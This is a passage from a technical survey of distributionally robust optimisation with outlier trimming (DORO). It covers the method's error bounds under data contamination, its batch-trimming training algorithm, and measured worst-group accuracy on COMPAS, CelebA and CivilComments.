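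### An infimum that turns out to be pessimistic

The "dual DRO" of Jin and colleagues, from whom the comparison of options X and Y came, also minimises over perturbations, and it would be easy to file it with the methods above. It perturbs the losses and leaves the probabilities alone. Sort the losses, write Δ_i for the step from each loss to the next higher one (the first step starts at zero), and let F_i be the share of points at or above step i. The mean loss is then Σ F_iΔ_i. The learner may replace the steps with others at a price of 1/δ per unit of divergence. With KL the result is

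(1/δ) Σ (1 − exp(−δF_i)) Δ_i.

At δ = 1 every step shrinks, but the highest shrinks least. The lowest step falls to 63% of its contribution to the mean, and the top step of the ten losses to 95%. A constant factor does not affect the minimiser, so only relative weights matter. These are now 15% for the contaminated point and 6% for the smallest loss. Jin and colleagues prove that the risk equals a constant times a worst case over reweightings, so the method is pessimistic despite its infimum. For small δ, the rescaled risk is roughly the mean plus δ/2 times the measure of spread they used to compare X and Y.

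Its weights depend on rank, which protects it somewhat from outliers. The contaminated point keeps its 15% whether its loss is 8 or 8,000. In one experiment, the task was to estimate the median of 1,000 numbers, nearly all of them −1 or 1 with equal probability. Out of 100 trials, dual DRO came within 0.01 of the true median 86 times, KL DRO 50 times and ERM 26 times. After the researchers added 300 to about 0.9% of the numbers, the counts were 84, 22 and 22.

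### Optimism about the training data with pessimism about the test data

A penalty can replace the cap in the DORO risk, which gives

inf over P′ of { R_DRO(θ; P′) + λKL(P′‖P_train) }.

For CVaR_α, the exchange of infima that gave the DORO formula works again, with the KL formula applied to the loss (ℓ − η)_+/α. The result is

inf over η of { η − λ log E_{P_train}[exp(−(ℓ − η)_+/(αλ))] }.

On the ten losses with α = 1/3 and λ = 1, this is 0.815 at η = 0.4, compared with 0.90 for CVaR-DORO. The objective need not be convex in η. Because λ is multiplied by α, lowering α to protect smaller groups, with λ fixed, also discounts high losses more steeply. At α = 0.05 and λ = 1, a loss only 0.1 above η has its weight divided by 7.4.

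Group labels allow a cleaner separation. Li, Beirami and colleagues apply a negative tilt to the points within each class and a positive tilt to the resulting class risks. The weights within a class always sum to one, so the negative tilt cannot remove a class whose losses are all high, and the positive tilt then increases that class's influence. They tested this on a biological dataset in which the common class was 20 times as large as the rare one. On clean data, accuracy on the rare class was 50% for ERM, 62% for chi-square DRO and 84% for the double tilt. When they reshuffled 30% of the labels, chi-square DRO fell to 5%, well below ERM at 24%, while the double tilt reached 78%.

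During training, Chen, Chern and colleagues take a pessimistic view of inputs by altering each image in the direction that raises its loss, and an optimistic view of labels by periodically reweighting the points by the TV rule. On handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, this cut the weights of 9,286 of the 9,600 mislabelled images to at most a quarter of their original values, along with those of 1,151 of the 38,400 correctly labelled images. Accuracy on unaltered test images was 96%, against 58% without the reweighting. On test images altered as strongly as the training images, accuracy was higher without the reweighting, at 88% against 83%, possibly because the alteration is computed from the true label and can leak it to the model.

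*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* replaces the single worst-case distribution with many candidate distributions, drawn from a Bayesian posterior (a Dirichlet process centred on a mixture of the empirical distribution and a prior guess). It averages a convex function of the model's risk over the draws, so draws with high risk count for more. Some draws have high risk only because they put extra mass on an outlier, so the method also filters out poorly fitting observations during training.

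## What minimising the trimmed risk guarantees

The DORO risk can understate the clean DRO risk, and Zhai and colleagues bound the difference by assuming that very large losses are rare in the clean data. Their main theorem compares the learned model with the best model the learner could have chosen with full knowledge of P. The theorem assumes that the learner knows P_train, as it would with unlimited data.

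### The bound for CVaR

Write D(θ) for the CVaR-DORO risk of a model θ, and let θ̂ minimise it. The true P is one of the compatible distributions, and D(θ) is the smallest CVaR over all of them, so

D(θ) ≤ CVaR_α(θ; P) for every θ.

We also need to know how far D(θ) can fall below the clean CVaR. Any compatible P′ satisfies (1 − ε)P′ + εR′ = (1 − ε)P + εR, because both sides equal P_train. Hence

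P − P′ = τ(R′ − R), with τ = ε/(1 − ε).

The probabilities that R′ and R give to any event differ by at most 1, so TV(P, P′) ≤ τ. This bound is informative only for ε < 1/2, because when ε ≥ 1/2, τ is at least 1 and a compatible distribution may not overlap with P at all. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), which considers the same combination of problems for models that predict the time until an event, allows any ε below 1.

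The next step turns this distance into a limit on CVaR. Where P has more mass than P′, the excess is a fraction φ(z) of P, with φ between 0 and 1 and a mean of at most τ under P. Every non-negative function g therefore satisfies

E_P[g] ≤ E_{P′}[g] + E_P[φg].

Take g = (ℓ − η)_+, where η is the best threshold for P′ in the dual form of CVaR. Losses are non-negative, so we can choose η ≥ 0, and then g is at most ℓ. The dual form gives

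CVaR_α(θ; P) ≤ CVaR_α(θ; P′) + E_P[φℓ]/α.

Let σ be the root-mean-square clean loss, √E_P[ℓ²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E_P[φℓ] is at most σ√E_P[φ²], and this is at most σ√τ because φ² ≤ φ. The inequality holds for every compatible P′, including the one that attains D(θ), so

CVaR_α(θ; P) ≤ D(θ) + σ√τ/α.

Now apply this at θ̂, and use D(θ̂) ≤ D(θ) ≤ CVaR_α(θ; P) for any other model θ. The result is

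CVaR_α(θ̂; P) ≤ inf_θ CVaR_α(θ; P) + σ√τ/α,

where σ is the root-mean-square clean loss of θ̂.

Lighter tails give a better rate. If σ_{2k} = E_P[ℓ^{2k}]^{1/(2k)} is finite at θ̂, Hölder's inequality lets us replace σ√τ with σ_{2k} τ^{1−1/(2k)}. The gap shrinks like ε^{1−1/(2k)}, which is √ε for a second moment (k = 1) and ε^{3/4} for a fourth (k = 2). Zhai and colleagues obtain the same rate from Markov's inequality, with an extra factor of 2k/(2k − 1).

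For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, their second-moment bound is about 2.0σ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz version is about 1.0σ. If the loss never exceeds B, the gap is at most τB/α, or about 0.10B. For classification error, B = 1, so the gap is at most about ten percentage points.

In the ten-loss example, with α = 1/3 and ε = 0.1, the term σ√τ/α equals σ, so the clean CVaR is at most 0.90 + σ. If the contaminated point is the one with loss 8.0, σ is 0.60 and the limit is 1.50, while the true value is 0.90. If it is the point with loss 0.1, σ is 2.73 and the limit is 3.63, while the true value is 3.37. A learner who knows that σ is at most 1 can rule out the second case.

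### How much better another method could do

To show that the rate is the best possible, Zhai and colleagues construct a choice between two models. Model θ₁ has the same loss Δ on every point. Model θ₀ has loss 0 on a share 1 − ε of the training distribution and a large loss M on the rest. The points with high loss may all be contamination, in which case θ₀ has loss 0 on clean data. Or the adversary's points may follow the same distribution as the clean ones, in which case P = P_train and the clean CVaR of θ₀ is εM/α for ε ≤ α.

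Both explanations produce the same P_train, so even unlimited data cannot separate them. Set Δ to half of εM/α. Whichever model the learner picks, it is worse than the other by Δ under one of the explanations. The moment condition allows M to be as large as σ_{2k} ε^{−1/(2k)}, which makes the unavoidable gap

σ_{2k} ε^{1−1/(2k)}/(2α).

When α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and k = 1, this is 0.5σ, half the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Another method could therefore improve on DORO's worst case by at most a factor of about two, unless it used more information about the clean data than a moment of the loss.

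### Why chi-square has a slower rate

For chi-square DORO the gap shrinks only like ε^{1/2−1/(2k)}, and Zhai and colleagues again prove a matching lower bound. The rate is slower than for CVaR because the chi-square risk can put more weight on a small part of the clean data. CVaR_0.1 multiplies probabilities by at most 10, so 1% of the clean data gets at most 10% of the weight, and 0.01% gets at most 0.1%. A chi-square ball with ρ = 4.5, which also protects groups of 10%, can give them 31% and 3%, because the largest weight it can put on a small share of the data falls only like the square root of that share. If the learner wrongly trims an ε share of clean points, their losses can be of order ε^{−1/(2k)}, and multiplying this by a weight of order √ε gives the rate.

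With only a second moment, the exponent is zero. An ε share of the clean data may then contribute substantially to the chi-square risk, however small ε is, and we cannot tell from P_train whether those points are genuine.

The proof also has to deal with the threshold η. For chi-square, the best η for P′ can be far below zero, where the excess ℓ − η is much larger than the loss itself. Zhai and colleagues set C = √(1 + 2ρ)/(2ρ) and distinguish two cases. If η is below −Cσ_{2k}, the losses under P′ must vary so much that the chi-square risk of P′ is at least √(1 + 2ρ) σ_{2k}. The risk of P never exceeds this value, as one sees by setting η = 0 in the dual, so P′ does not understate it. If η is higher, the 2k-th moment of the excess is under control, and Hölder's inequality gives a gap of at most

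√(1 + 2ρ) (1 + C) σ_{2k} τ^{1/2−1/(2k)}.

The published proof has a different constant because one of its integrals lacks a factor of two. The published bound still holds because the constant from Hölder's inequality is smaller than the published one.

The table gives the limits for α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 4.5. The upper limits use the Cauchy–Schwarz and Hölder constants, and the lower limits come from the two-model construction.

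| Condition on the clean loss | CVaR, upper | CVaR, lower | Chi-square, upper | Chi-square, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second moment σ² | 1.0σ | 0.5σ | 3.2σ, for any ε | 1.0σ |
| Fourth moment σ₄⁴ | 0.32σ₄ | 0.16σ₄ | 1.35σ₄ | 0.49σ₄ |
| Never above B | 0.10B | 0.05B | 0.43B | 0.15B |

### The worst group

Since CVaR_α bounds the risk of every group with a clean share of at least α, a limit on the clean CVaR is also a limit on the worst group risk:

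R_max(θ; P) ≤ D(θ) + σ√τ/α.

Zhai and colleagues state their result as a maximum instead. If the root-mean-square clean loss is at most σ for every model, then

R_max(θ; P) ≤ 3 · max{ D(θ), σ√τ/α }.

This follows from their version of the CVaR bound, in which the gap is 2σ√τ/α. If the clean CVaR is above 3σ√τ/α, the gap is less than two thirds of the clean CVaR, so D(θ) is at least one third of it. Otherwise the clean CVaR is at most 3σ√τ/α, and so is the worst group risk. The sum is more useful because it is never larger than the maximum. For α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and a model with D(θ) = 0.5σ, the maximum is 3.0σ and the sum is 1.5σ.

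A limit of 3.0σ is barely informative here, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality already limits the mean loss of any group of share α to σ/√α, which is 3.16σ for α = 0.1, whatever the learner does. The same limit applies to the clean CVaR. The bounds become vacuous when they reach this trivial limit. At α = 0.1, the maximum form is vacuous from ε = 1.1% upwards, the published CVaR gap from 2.4%, and the Cauchy–Schwarz gap from 9.1%, where τ reaches α.

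Once ε is at least α, better proofs would not help much, because the points with loss M in the two-model construction can fill the whole worst share α of the clean distribution. If losses can be anything up to B, every learner then risks a gap of B/2.

Zhai and colleagues selected α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 for CVaR-DORO on a dataset of 269,038 online comments. The smallest of the 16 groups they evaluate has 1,003 training comments, or 0.37% of the data. CVaR_0.1 does not bound the risk of such a small group, and lowering α to 0.0037 would put it below ε, where the guarantee is vacuous. Trimming 1% of the data could also remove the whole group.

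The theorem also compares θ̂ with the model that has the best clean CVaR, and that model may not have the best worst-group risk. A model with loss 1 on half the points of every group and 0 on the rest has a worst-group risk of 0.5 but a CVaR_0.2 of 1. Minimising CVaR_0.2 would therefore favour a model with loss 0.9 everywhere over this one, even without contamination.

### When the adversary can also delete data

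Zhai and colleagues prove their theorems for Huber contamination. The extension to strong contamination that follows is not in their paper. It needs two changes because P may no longer be compatible with the training data once the adversary can remove points.

Let S be the clean sample of N points and T the sample after the adversary has replaced εN of them. Write D_T(θ) for the CVaR-DORO risk on T. Give equal weight to the (1 − ε)N clean points that survive. No weight exceeds 1/((1 − ε)N), so the survivors form a compatible distribution, and D_T(θ) is at most their CVaR_α. The worst share α of the survivors consists of α(1 − ε)N clean points, and their mean loss cannot exceed that of the α(1 − ε)N worst points in S. Hence

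D_T(θ) ≤ CVaR_{α(1−ε)}(θ; S).

For the other direction, let P′ be any distribution compatible with T. It is within TV distance ε of T, because T is a mixture that gives P′ a weight of 1 − ε. T is itself within ε of S, so P′ is within 2ε of S. The earlier argument then applies with 2ε in place of τ:

CVaR_α(θ̂; S) ≤ inf_θ CVaR_{α(1−ε)}(θ; S) + σ√(2ε)/α,

where σ is now the root-mean-square loss of θ̂ on the clean sample. The same proof covers TV contamination, with P in place of S and P_train in place of T.

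Protecting a slightly smaller share raises CVaR by at most about 1% at ε = 0.01, since for non-negative losses CVaR_{α(1−ε)} is at most CVaR_α/(1 − ε). The larger radius has a greater effect. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it raises the gap from 1.0σ to 1.4σ, or from 2.0σ to 2.8σ with the published constant. For a loss that never exceeds B, the gap doubles to 0.20B.

The bound becomes vacuous when 2ε reaches α. If a group makes up 5% of the clean sample and ε = 0.025, the adversary can delete half of the group, and the learner may then trim the other half if those points have the highest losses. The training objective would then contain no information about the group.

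### What the bounds take for granted

The CVaR theorem requires a finite moment of the loss only at the learned model θ̂. Li and colleagues read this condition as uniform over all models, which is stricter than the proof requires. The weaker condition is still hard to use, because the learner doesn't know the clean loss distribution of θ̂ and the adversary influences which model is learned.

Suppose that ε = 0.01 and that θ̂ has a loss of 1,000 on 1% of the clean data and no loss elsewhere. If the contaminated points also have no loss, the learner trims all the high losses, so the CVaR-DORO risk is zero, while the clean CVaR_0.1 is 100. The theorem holds, since σ is also 100 and the bound is 100.5. But the learner would need to know σ to detect the high clean risk, and σ depends entirely on the trimmed points. A uniform moment bound would solve this problem, and the maximum form of the group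 bound assumes one. Such a bound exists if the loss is bounded, but not for linear regression with squared error and unrestricted coefficients, because the loss grows without limit as the coefficients grow.

The theorem also covers only exact minimisers. If the learner finds a model whose DORO risk is within δ of the minimum, the same chain of inequalities holds with δ added to the gap. For a neural network, nobody knows δ, since the objective is not convex and training may stop far from the minimum.

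Sampling error, which the theorems leave out, can be larger than the contamination gap. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and B, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with N = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the distribution function of the losses in the sample is within r = 0.0136 of the true one. The CVaR-DORO risk can then differ from its population value by up to rB/(α(1 − ε)), which is 0.14B at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, compared with 0.10B for contamination. Because θ̂ depends on the sample, a guarantee for it needs a bound that holds for all models at once, which takes more data.

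*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) addresses both outliers and sampling error with a different estimate of the mean loss. It splits the N observations into K blocks of equal size and takes the median of the blocks' mean losses. An outlier can affect only its own block's mean, so the median remains reliable as long as most blocks contain no outliers. The paper describes the error as shrinking like N^{−1/2} despite a constant fraction of outliers. But if an adversary controls a fixed share ε of the points, K must exceed 2εN to guarantee that most blocks are clean. Each block then has fewer than 1/(2ε) points, and an error of order √ε remains however large N is.

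### The objection at zero shift

Li and colleagues use mean estimation with the loss ‖θ − z‖² to show that DORO's guarantee is weaker than the classical ones when there is no shift (α = 1). For this loss, the excess expected loss of an estimate equals its squared distance from the true mean, so a bound of order √ε on the excess loss gives a distance of order ε^{1/4}. The bound assumes that the loss has a finite second moment, which means that the data have a finite fourth moment. Under that assumption, robust estimators achieve a distance of order ε^{3/4}. At ε = 0.01, ε^{1/4} is about 0.32 and ε^{3/4} is about 0.03.

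One reply is that the theorem covers every non-negative loss. The two-model construction also works at α = 1, so a moment assumption on the loss alone cannot give a better rate than √ε. The classical estimators do better because they use the fact that the loss is a squared distance.

The exact DORO minimiser benefits from that fact too, at least in one dimension, although the general theorem does not reflect it. Let the true mean be 0 and let s = E_P[z⁴]^{1/4}. At the minimiser θ̂, the learner trims the points beyond some distance r from θ̂, and θ̂ is the mean of the rest. Let u ≤ τ be the share of the clean distribution that the learner trims. The trimmed and contaminated masses are both ε, so the contaminated mass that survives equals the trimmed clean mass, (1 − ε)u.

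By Hölder's inequality, losing the clean points moves the mean by at most su^{3/4}. The surviving contaminated points are within r of θ̂, while the trimmed clean points are at least r away. The survivors therefore have no more effect than clean points of the same mass could have had, which again is at most su^{3/4}, apart from terms of order u|θ̂|. Collecting these terms gives

|θ̂| ≤ 2sτ^{3/4}/(1 − 2τ) for ε < 1/3.

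This is the classical rate. At ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.065s, compared with about 0.32s from the general CVaR bound. In one dimension the learner can find the exact minimiser by sorting the data and choosing the (1 − ε)N consecutive points with the smallest variance.

The objection is harder to answer in high dimensions. Li and colleagues consider clean data from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, with all the contaminated points at distance √d from the origin along one axis. Nearly all clean points are also about √d from the origin, so the contaminated points have similar losses to the clean ones and trimming doesn't remove them. The estimate is then off by at least about ε√d. Li and colleagues use the example to criticise DORO's training algorithm, but the exact minimiser also keeps the contaminated points.

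They conclude that DORO does not achieve the dimension-free error claimed in its theory. However, the example does not contradict the theorem, because σ is about d here. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an excess loss of about 1,000, and the actual excess is about 1, on a clean mean loss of 10,000. This is negligible for a learner who cares only about the loss, but a learner who wants the mean itself gets an estimate that is off by a full standard deviation of a single coordinate. With enough data, the robust mean estimators that Blanchet and colleagues review would have an error of order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.02 times a constant. Li and colleagues make an assumption about the covariance of the inputs instead of the loss, and for linear models they obtain an error of order √ε that depends on the dimension only through the size of the best coefficients.

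## Training with the trimmed risk: the algorithm and its measured results

The error bounds for the DORO risk apply to an exact minimiser, and nobody knows how to find one for a neural network. Zhai and colleagues instead use an ordinary training loop that trims each batch before taking a gradient step.

### One training step

The learner draws a batch of n training points, computes their losses under the current model and drops the εn points with the highest losses, rounding εn down to a whole number. On the remaining points, it finds the η that minimises the expression in the dual form of the DRO risk. This expression is convex in η, so a one-dimensional search finds the minimum quickly. Zhai and colleagues use Brent's method, a standard numerical routine. The learner then holds η fixed and updates θ with one gradient step on the same expression.

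If the ten losses in the example form a batch, then with ε = 0.1 and α = 1/3, a CVaR-DORO step averages the gradients of only the three points with losses 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. In the experiments on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, each batch contained 400 images. With ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, the learner dropped the two with the highest losses and trained on the next 80 or so.

### Trimming a batch instead of the whole dataset

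Trimming by batch takes little computation because the learner never computes the losses of the whole dataset at once. Zhai and colleagues add that it requires no retraining and works on data that arrive continuously. It also discards no point permanently, since the learner may drop a point from one batch and keep it in a later one.

The drawback is that the learner drops the same number of points from every batch, although the number of contaminated points varies. Zhai and colleagues trained on online comments in batches of 128 with ε = 0.01, so the learner dropped one comment per batch. Suppose that ε is correct, so 1% of the comments are contaminated, and that these always have the highest losses. Then 28% of batches contain no contaminated comment, and the learner drops a clean one. Another 37% contain two or more, and at least one of them stays. Even then, 43% of the contaminated comments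 remain overall. With α = 0.1, they receive about 4% of the weight on average, compared with 10% under ordinary CVaR and zero if the learner trimmed across the whole dataset at once.

Dropping three comments per batch would reduce the share that escapes to 4%, but would also drop about 1.4% of the clean comments. Larger batches also help. With 12,800 comments per batch and ε = 0.01, only 3.5% would escape. Because the number of comments to trim is rounded down, any ε below 0.78% trims nothing in a batch of 128.

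The average step therefore doesn't follow the gradient of the DORO risk of the full dataset. In *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020) analyse the same effect in a simpler method, which draws k points at random and takes a gradient step on the one with the lowest loss. With k = 2 and ten training points, it chooses the point with the lowest loss 19% of the time and the point with the highest loss 1%, with the other probabilities evenly spaced in between. They show that the method in effect minimises a function other than the mean loss, and that this function can be non-convex even when every loss is convex and the data contain no outliers.

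### How trimming can keep the wrong points

A learner who trims has to choose both a model and a set of points to keep. If the losses are convex, the problem is convex in the model for a fixed set of points, and it is always linear in the points' weights for a fixed model. It is not convex in the two together, because the objective multiplies weights by losses. For example, the term v(1 − w)², where v is a point's weight and w is the model's parameter, is 0 at both v = 0, w = −1 and v = 1, w = 1. Halfway between them, at v = 0.5, w = 0, it is 0.5, whereas a convex function could be at most 0 there.

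The following regression shows the consequences. We fit y = wx with squared error to eight clean points, with x = 1 or x = −1 and y = x, so that w = 1 fits them perfectly. The adversary adds two points at (10, −10), which w = −1 would fit perfectly. Least squares on all ten points gives

w = (8 − 200)/(8 + 200) = −0.923.

The planted points dominate because their inputs are ten times as large. At w = −0.923, each clean point has a loss of 3.70 and each planted point a loss of 0.59. If the learner trims the two points with the highest losses, it removes two clean points. Refitting to the remaining eight gives w = (6 − 200)/(6 + 200) = −0.942. The clean points still have the higher losses there, so further rounds change nothing.

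The trimmed mean at this w is 2.91. It rises to 3.31 at w = −0.818, where the clean and planted losses are equal, then falls to zero at w = 1, the global minimum. At w = 0, the clean points have a loss of 1 and the planted points a loss of 100, so a learner that starts there trims the planted points and refits to w = 1.

That success depends on trimming the whole dataset. If the learner instead draws random batches of ten points from the same distribution, some batches contain more than two planted points. Trimming 20% of each batch then misses some of them, and their gradients are up to 100 times as large as those of clean points. Starting from w = 0, following the average step leads to about w = −0.73 with batches of ten and about w = 0.22 with batches of 1,000. Trimming 25% instead of 20% from batches of 1,000 leaves hardly any planted points and brings w back to about 1, which is a practical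 reason to set ε somewhat above the true contamination fraction.

Adding the worst case over subpopulations removes the trap in this example, but not in general. For any α up to 0.75, the worst fraction α of the eight kept points contains only clean points, so the CVaR-DORO risk here is (1 − w)² for every w. However, for the earlier dataset with a third of its mass at each of −1, 0 and 1, trimmed by a third, CVaR-DORO with α = 1/2 has minima of 0.25 at θ = −0.5 and θ = 0.5 and a peak of 1 between them.

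Trying every set of kept points is infeasible, since there are more than 10^139 ways to drop 100 points out of 1,000. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, cite a result that minimising the trimmed loss exactly is hard even for linear regression. Their method alternates between selecting the points with the lowest losses and retraining the model on them, as in the example above. Zhai and colleagues based their algorithm on this method, and used a simple version of it when they removed 1,000 high-loss defendants from the COMPAS reoffending dataset.

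Shen and Sanghavi prove that for linear regression with arbitrarily corrupted outputs, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from a term proportional to the noise in the clean outputs. The theorem requires that the clean share of the data exceed a certain constant, that the kept share be smaller than the clean share, and that the adversary leave the inputs unchanged. If the two planted points in the example were at x = 1 and had the same wrong output, whatever its value, their losses under the first fit would be 16 times those of the clean points, and one round of trimming would recover w = 1. The noise term doesn't vanish with more data, and Shen and Sanghavi's simulations confirm that the method's error can stay above zero however large the sample. The exact minimiser of the trimmed loss is consistent under suitable conditions, so this error comes from the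 algorithm.

Shah and colleagues give a condition under which their method avoids bad local minima. It covers squared losses in one dimension, where all the clean points favour one value and all the outliers another. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The method's probability of choosing an outlier must always be below 1/(1 + κ√κ). If all curvatures are equal, this limit is one half, and with k = 2 the method tolerates up to 29% outliers. In the regression example, κ is 100, so the limit is 0.1%, but the probability of choosing one of the two planted points can reach 36%. Increasing k makes the condition harder to satisfy, because the method then favours whichever points already fit well.

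For small regressions, an exact solver can show how often an alternating method fails to reach the optimum. In the online supplement to *Integrating Data Cleaning and Robustification*, Bilgiç, Qian and Zeng drop a fixed share of the points and minimise the largest absolute errors among the rest, which is CVaR-DORO with absolute loss. On 50 simulated datasets with outliers in both inputs and outputs, the alternating method never came within 1% of the optimum, and its average training loss was 107.5, compared with 24.6 at the optimum. On 50 datasets with outliers only in the outputs, it came within 1% 15 times, and its average loss was 2.5% above the optimum. A neighbourhood search around the solution found the optimum in all 100 cases.

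With outliers in inputs and outputs, trimming reduced the mean squared test error of worst-case regression from 28.7 to 1.09. Trimming without the worst-case objective did nearly as well, at 1.13, which is unsurprising because the test had no shift between groups.

### Accuracy on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO by training a two-layer network on COMPAS, an 18-layer image network on CelebA and the language model BERT on CivilComments-Wilds, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. They chose not to add any contamination. CelebA and CivilComments each have 16 groups, each pairing one of eight attributes with one of two labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals from ten runs on COMPAS and CelebA and five on CivilComments.

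| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

DORO has higher worst-group accuracy than DRO in all six comparisons, but the evidence is uneven. If the runs are independent, CVaR-DORO gains 5.7 points over CVaR on CelebA, with a margin of error of about 3.9. On CivilComments it gains 4.1 points with a margin of 4.9, so the data are compatible with no gain. Chi-square DORO's gains on these two datasets are also smaller than their margins. On COMPAS both gains over DRO are clear, but CVaR-DORO's advantage over ERM corresponds to at most about six of the roughly 2,160 defendants outside the training set. The researchers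 used the same random split in every run, so the margins of error don't show how much the results depend on that split.

Average accuracy mostly rose as well. On CelebA it was 82.8% for CVaR and 92.9% for CVaR-DORO, compared with 95.0% for ERM. Zhai and colleagues conclude that DORO consistently improves both kinds of accuracy, but on CelebA chi-square DORO averaged 82.2%, lower than chi-square DRO's 83.9%. DORO also had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers searched over both α and ε for DORO but only over α for DRO.

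DORO's accuracy also fluctuated less during training. The next table shows the standard deviation of test accuracy, in percentage points, across the 30 passes over CelebA with ε = 0.01.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR-DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Chi-square DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Chi-square DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

Trimming removed most of the instability in average accuracy but only a fifth to a third of it in worst-group accuracy, so contamination is probably not the only cause. Another may be the small size of the worst group. An average batch contains only 3.4 photographs of blond men, and at ε = 0.01 the learner drops four images per batch. If the photographs of blond men are the hardest to classify, the learner may often drop all of them.

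The best values of α were far from the theory's. With ε = 0.01, both versions of DORO did best on CelebA's worst group at α = 0.25, about 30 times the share of the smallest group. The improvement for small groups is therefore an empirical finding that the theory doesn't guarantee. The choice of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5 for COMPAS is also surprising, because CVaR-DORO then drops the highest fifth of losses and trains on the next two fifths, ignoring both the hardest and the easiest cases.

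### Selecting a model without group labels

The learner in these experiments didn't see group labels during training, but Zhai and colleagues used them to select models. They saved a model after every pass over the data, or more often on CivilComments, and selected the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They chose α and ε by worst-group accuracy too. They acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for a method meant for groups that nobody has identified. They repeated the selection on CelebA with three rules that don't need group labels. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy of the selected models, with α = 0.2 and, for DORO, ε = 0.005.

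| Training method | Best worst-group accuracy | Best average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Chi-square DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

Without group labels, CVaR-DORO loses at least 27 points and no longer beats ERM. Even this comparison may overstate DORO's performance, because the researchers had already used group labels to choose its α and ε.

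In the first column, the worst-group accuracies of CVaR_0.2 and CVaR-DORO differ by 22 points, even though the two methods share 78 of their 80 training images on any given batch. CVaR_0.2 trains on the 80 images with the highest losses, and CVaR-DORO on roughly the 3rd to the 82nd. The two dropped images may have a large effect, since confidently wrong predictions have the largest gradients. But selecting the best of 30 models also favors chance high points, and the standard deviations above are large, so 72.2% is higher than the typical accuracy of those models.

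Zhai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the gap between CVaR and the worst-group risk, which CVaR only bounds from above. They also cite a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which implies that no label-free rule can be provably better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy, because every rule does no better for some possible groups. A provably better rule therefore requires some assumption about the groups. *Contextures* (2025), Zhai's dissertation, presents the 2021 DORO results again and still describes selection without worst-group accuracy as extremely hard.

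### Choosing ε

The best trimming fractions in the 2021 experiments were 0.2 on COMPAS, 0.005 or 0.01 on CelebA, and 0.01 on CivilComments. The true contamination of these datasets is unknown, so we can't tell whether the best fractions match it. Tests with artificial errors are more informative on this question.

Shen and Sanghavi trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and trimmed five percentage points more than the true share of wrong labels. With 30% of labels wrong at random, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 88.2%, compared with 90.7% for a network trained only on the clean images. When the wrong labels in each class all pointed to the same other class, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 87.1%. They stopped the early rounds of training before the network could memorise wrong labels, because a memorised label has a low loss.

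Trimming too much data can do more harm than leaving the contamination in. On a small sample of handwritten digits with 10% of the labels systematically wrong, ordinary training reached 92.4% accuracy. Trimming 15% of the data gave 92.7%, but trimming 25% gave 90.6%.

The right margin also depends on the attack. Bilgiç and colleagues poisoned abalone, a standard regression dataset, with an attack called StatP. When 10% of the points were poisoned, trimming 10% removed only 32% of the poisoned points, while trimming 25% removed 88% and reduced the mean squared error from 9.88 to 7.18. When 5% were poisoned, trimming 5% removed 80% of the poisoned points, and trimming 20% instead raised the error from 5.85 to 6.27.

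Bilgiç and colleagues also propose a way to estimate ε from the training data. The learner computes the smallest total loss from keeping l points, for every l from half the dataset to all of it. While clean points remain, each additional point should add about the same amount. Once the learner has to include outliers, the increments grow, and fitting two straight lines to the increments locates the change. In the regression example, the smallest total loss is zero for up to eight points and jumps to 27 at nine, which correctly gives ε = 0.2. The method needs good solutions to the trimmed problem for many values of l, although they suggest running it on a small subsample. It also can't distinguish outliers from a small group of clean points that the model fits badly, because both would make the increments grow.

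### Later tests

Two studies from 2026, neither of which tests DORO, complicate the claim that ordinary DRO performs poorly on real data. On Chen and colleagues' comment classification task, CVaR reached 23.0% on the worst of 16 groups and chi-square DRO reached 24.7%, against 2.2% for ERM. Zhai and colleagues had found almost no difference between these methods on comments. Chen and colleagues used linear models on fixed features, so the benefit of DRO seems to depend heavily on the model and how it is tuned.

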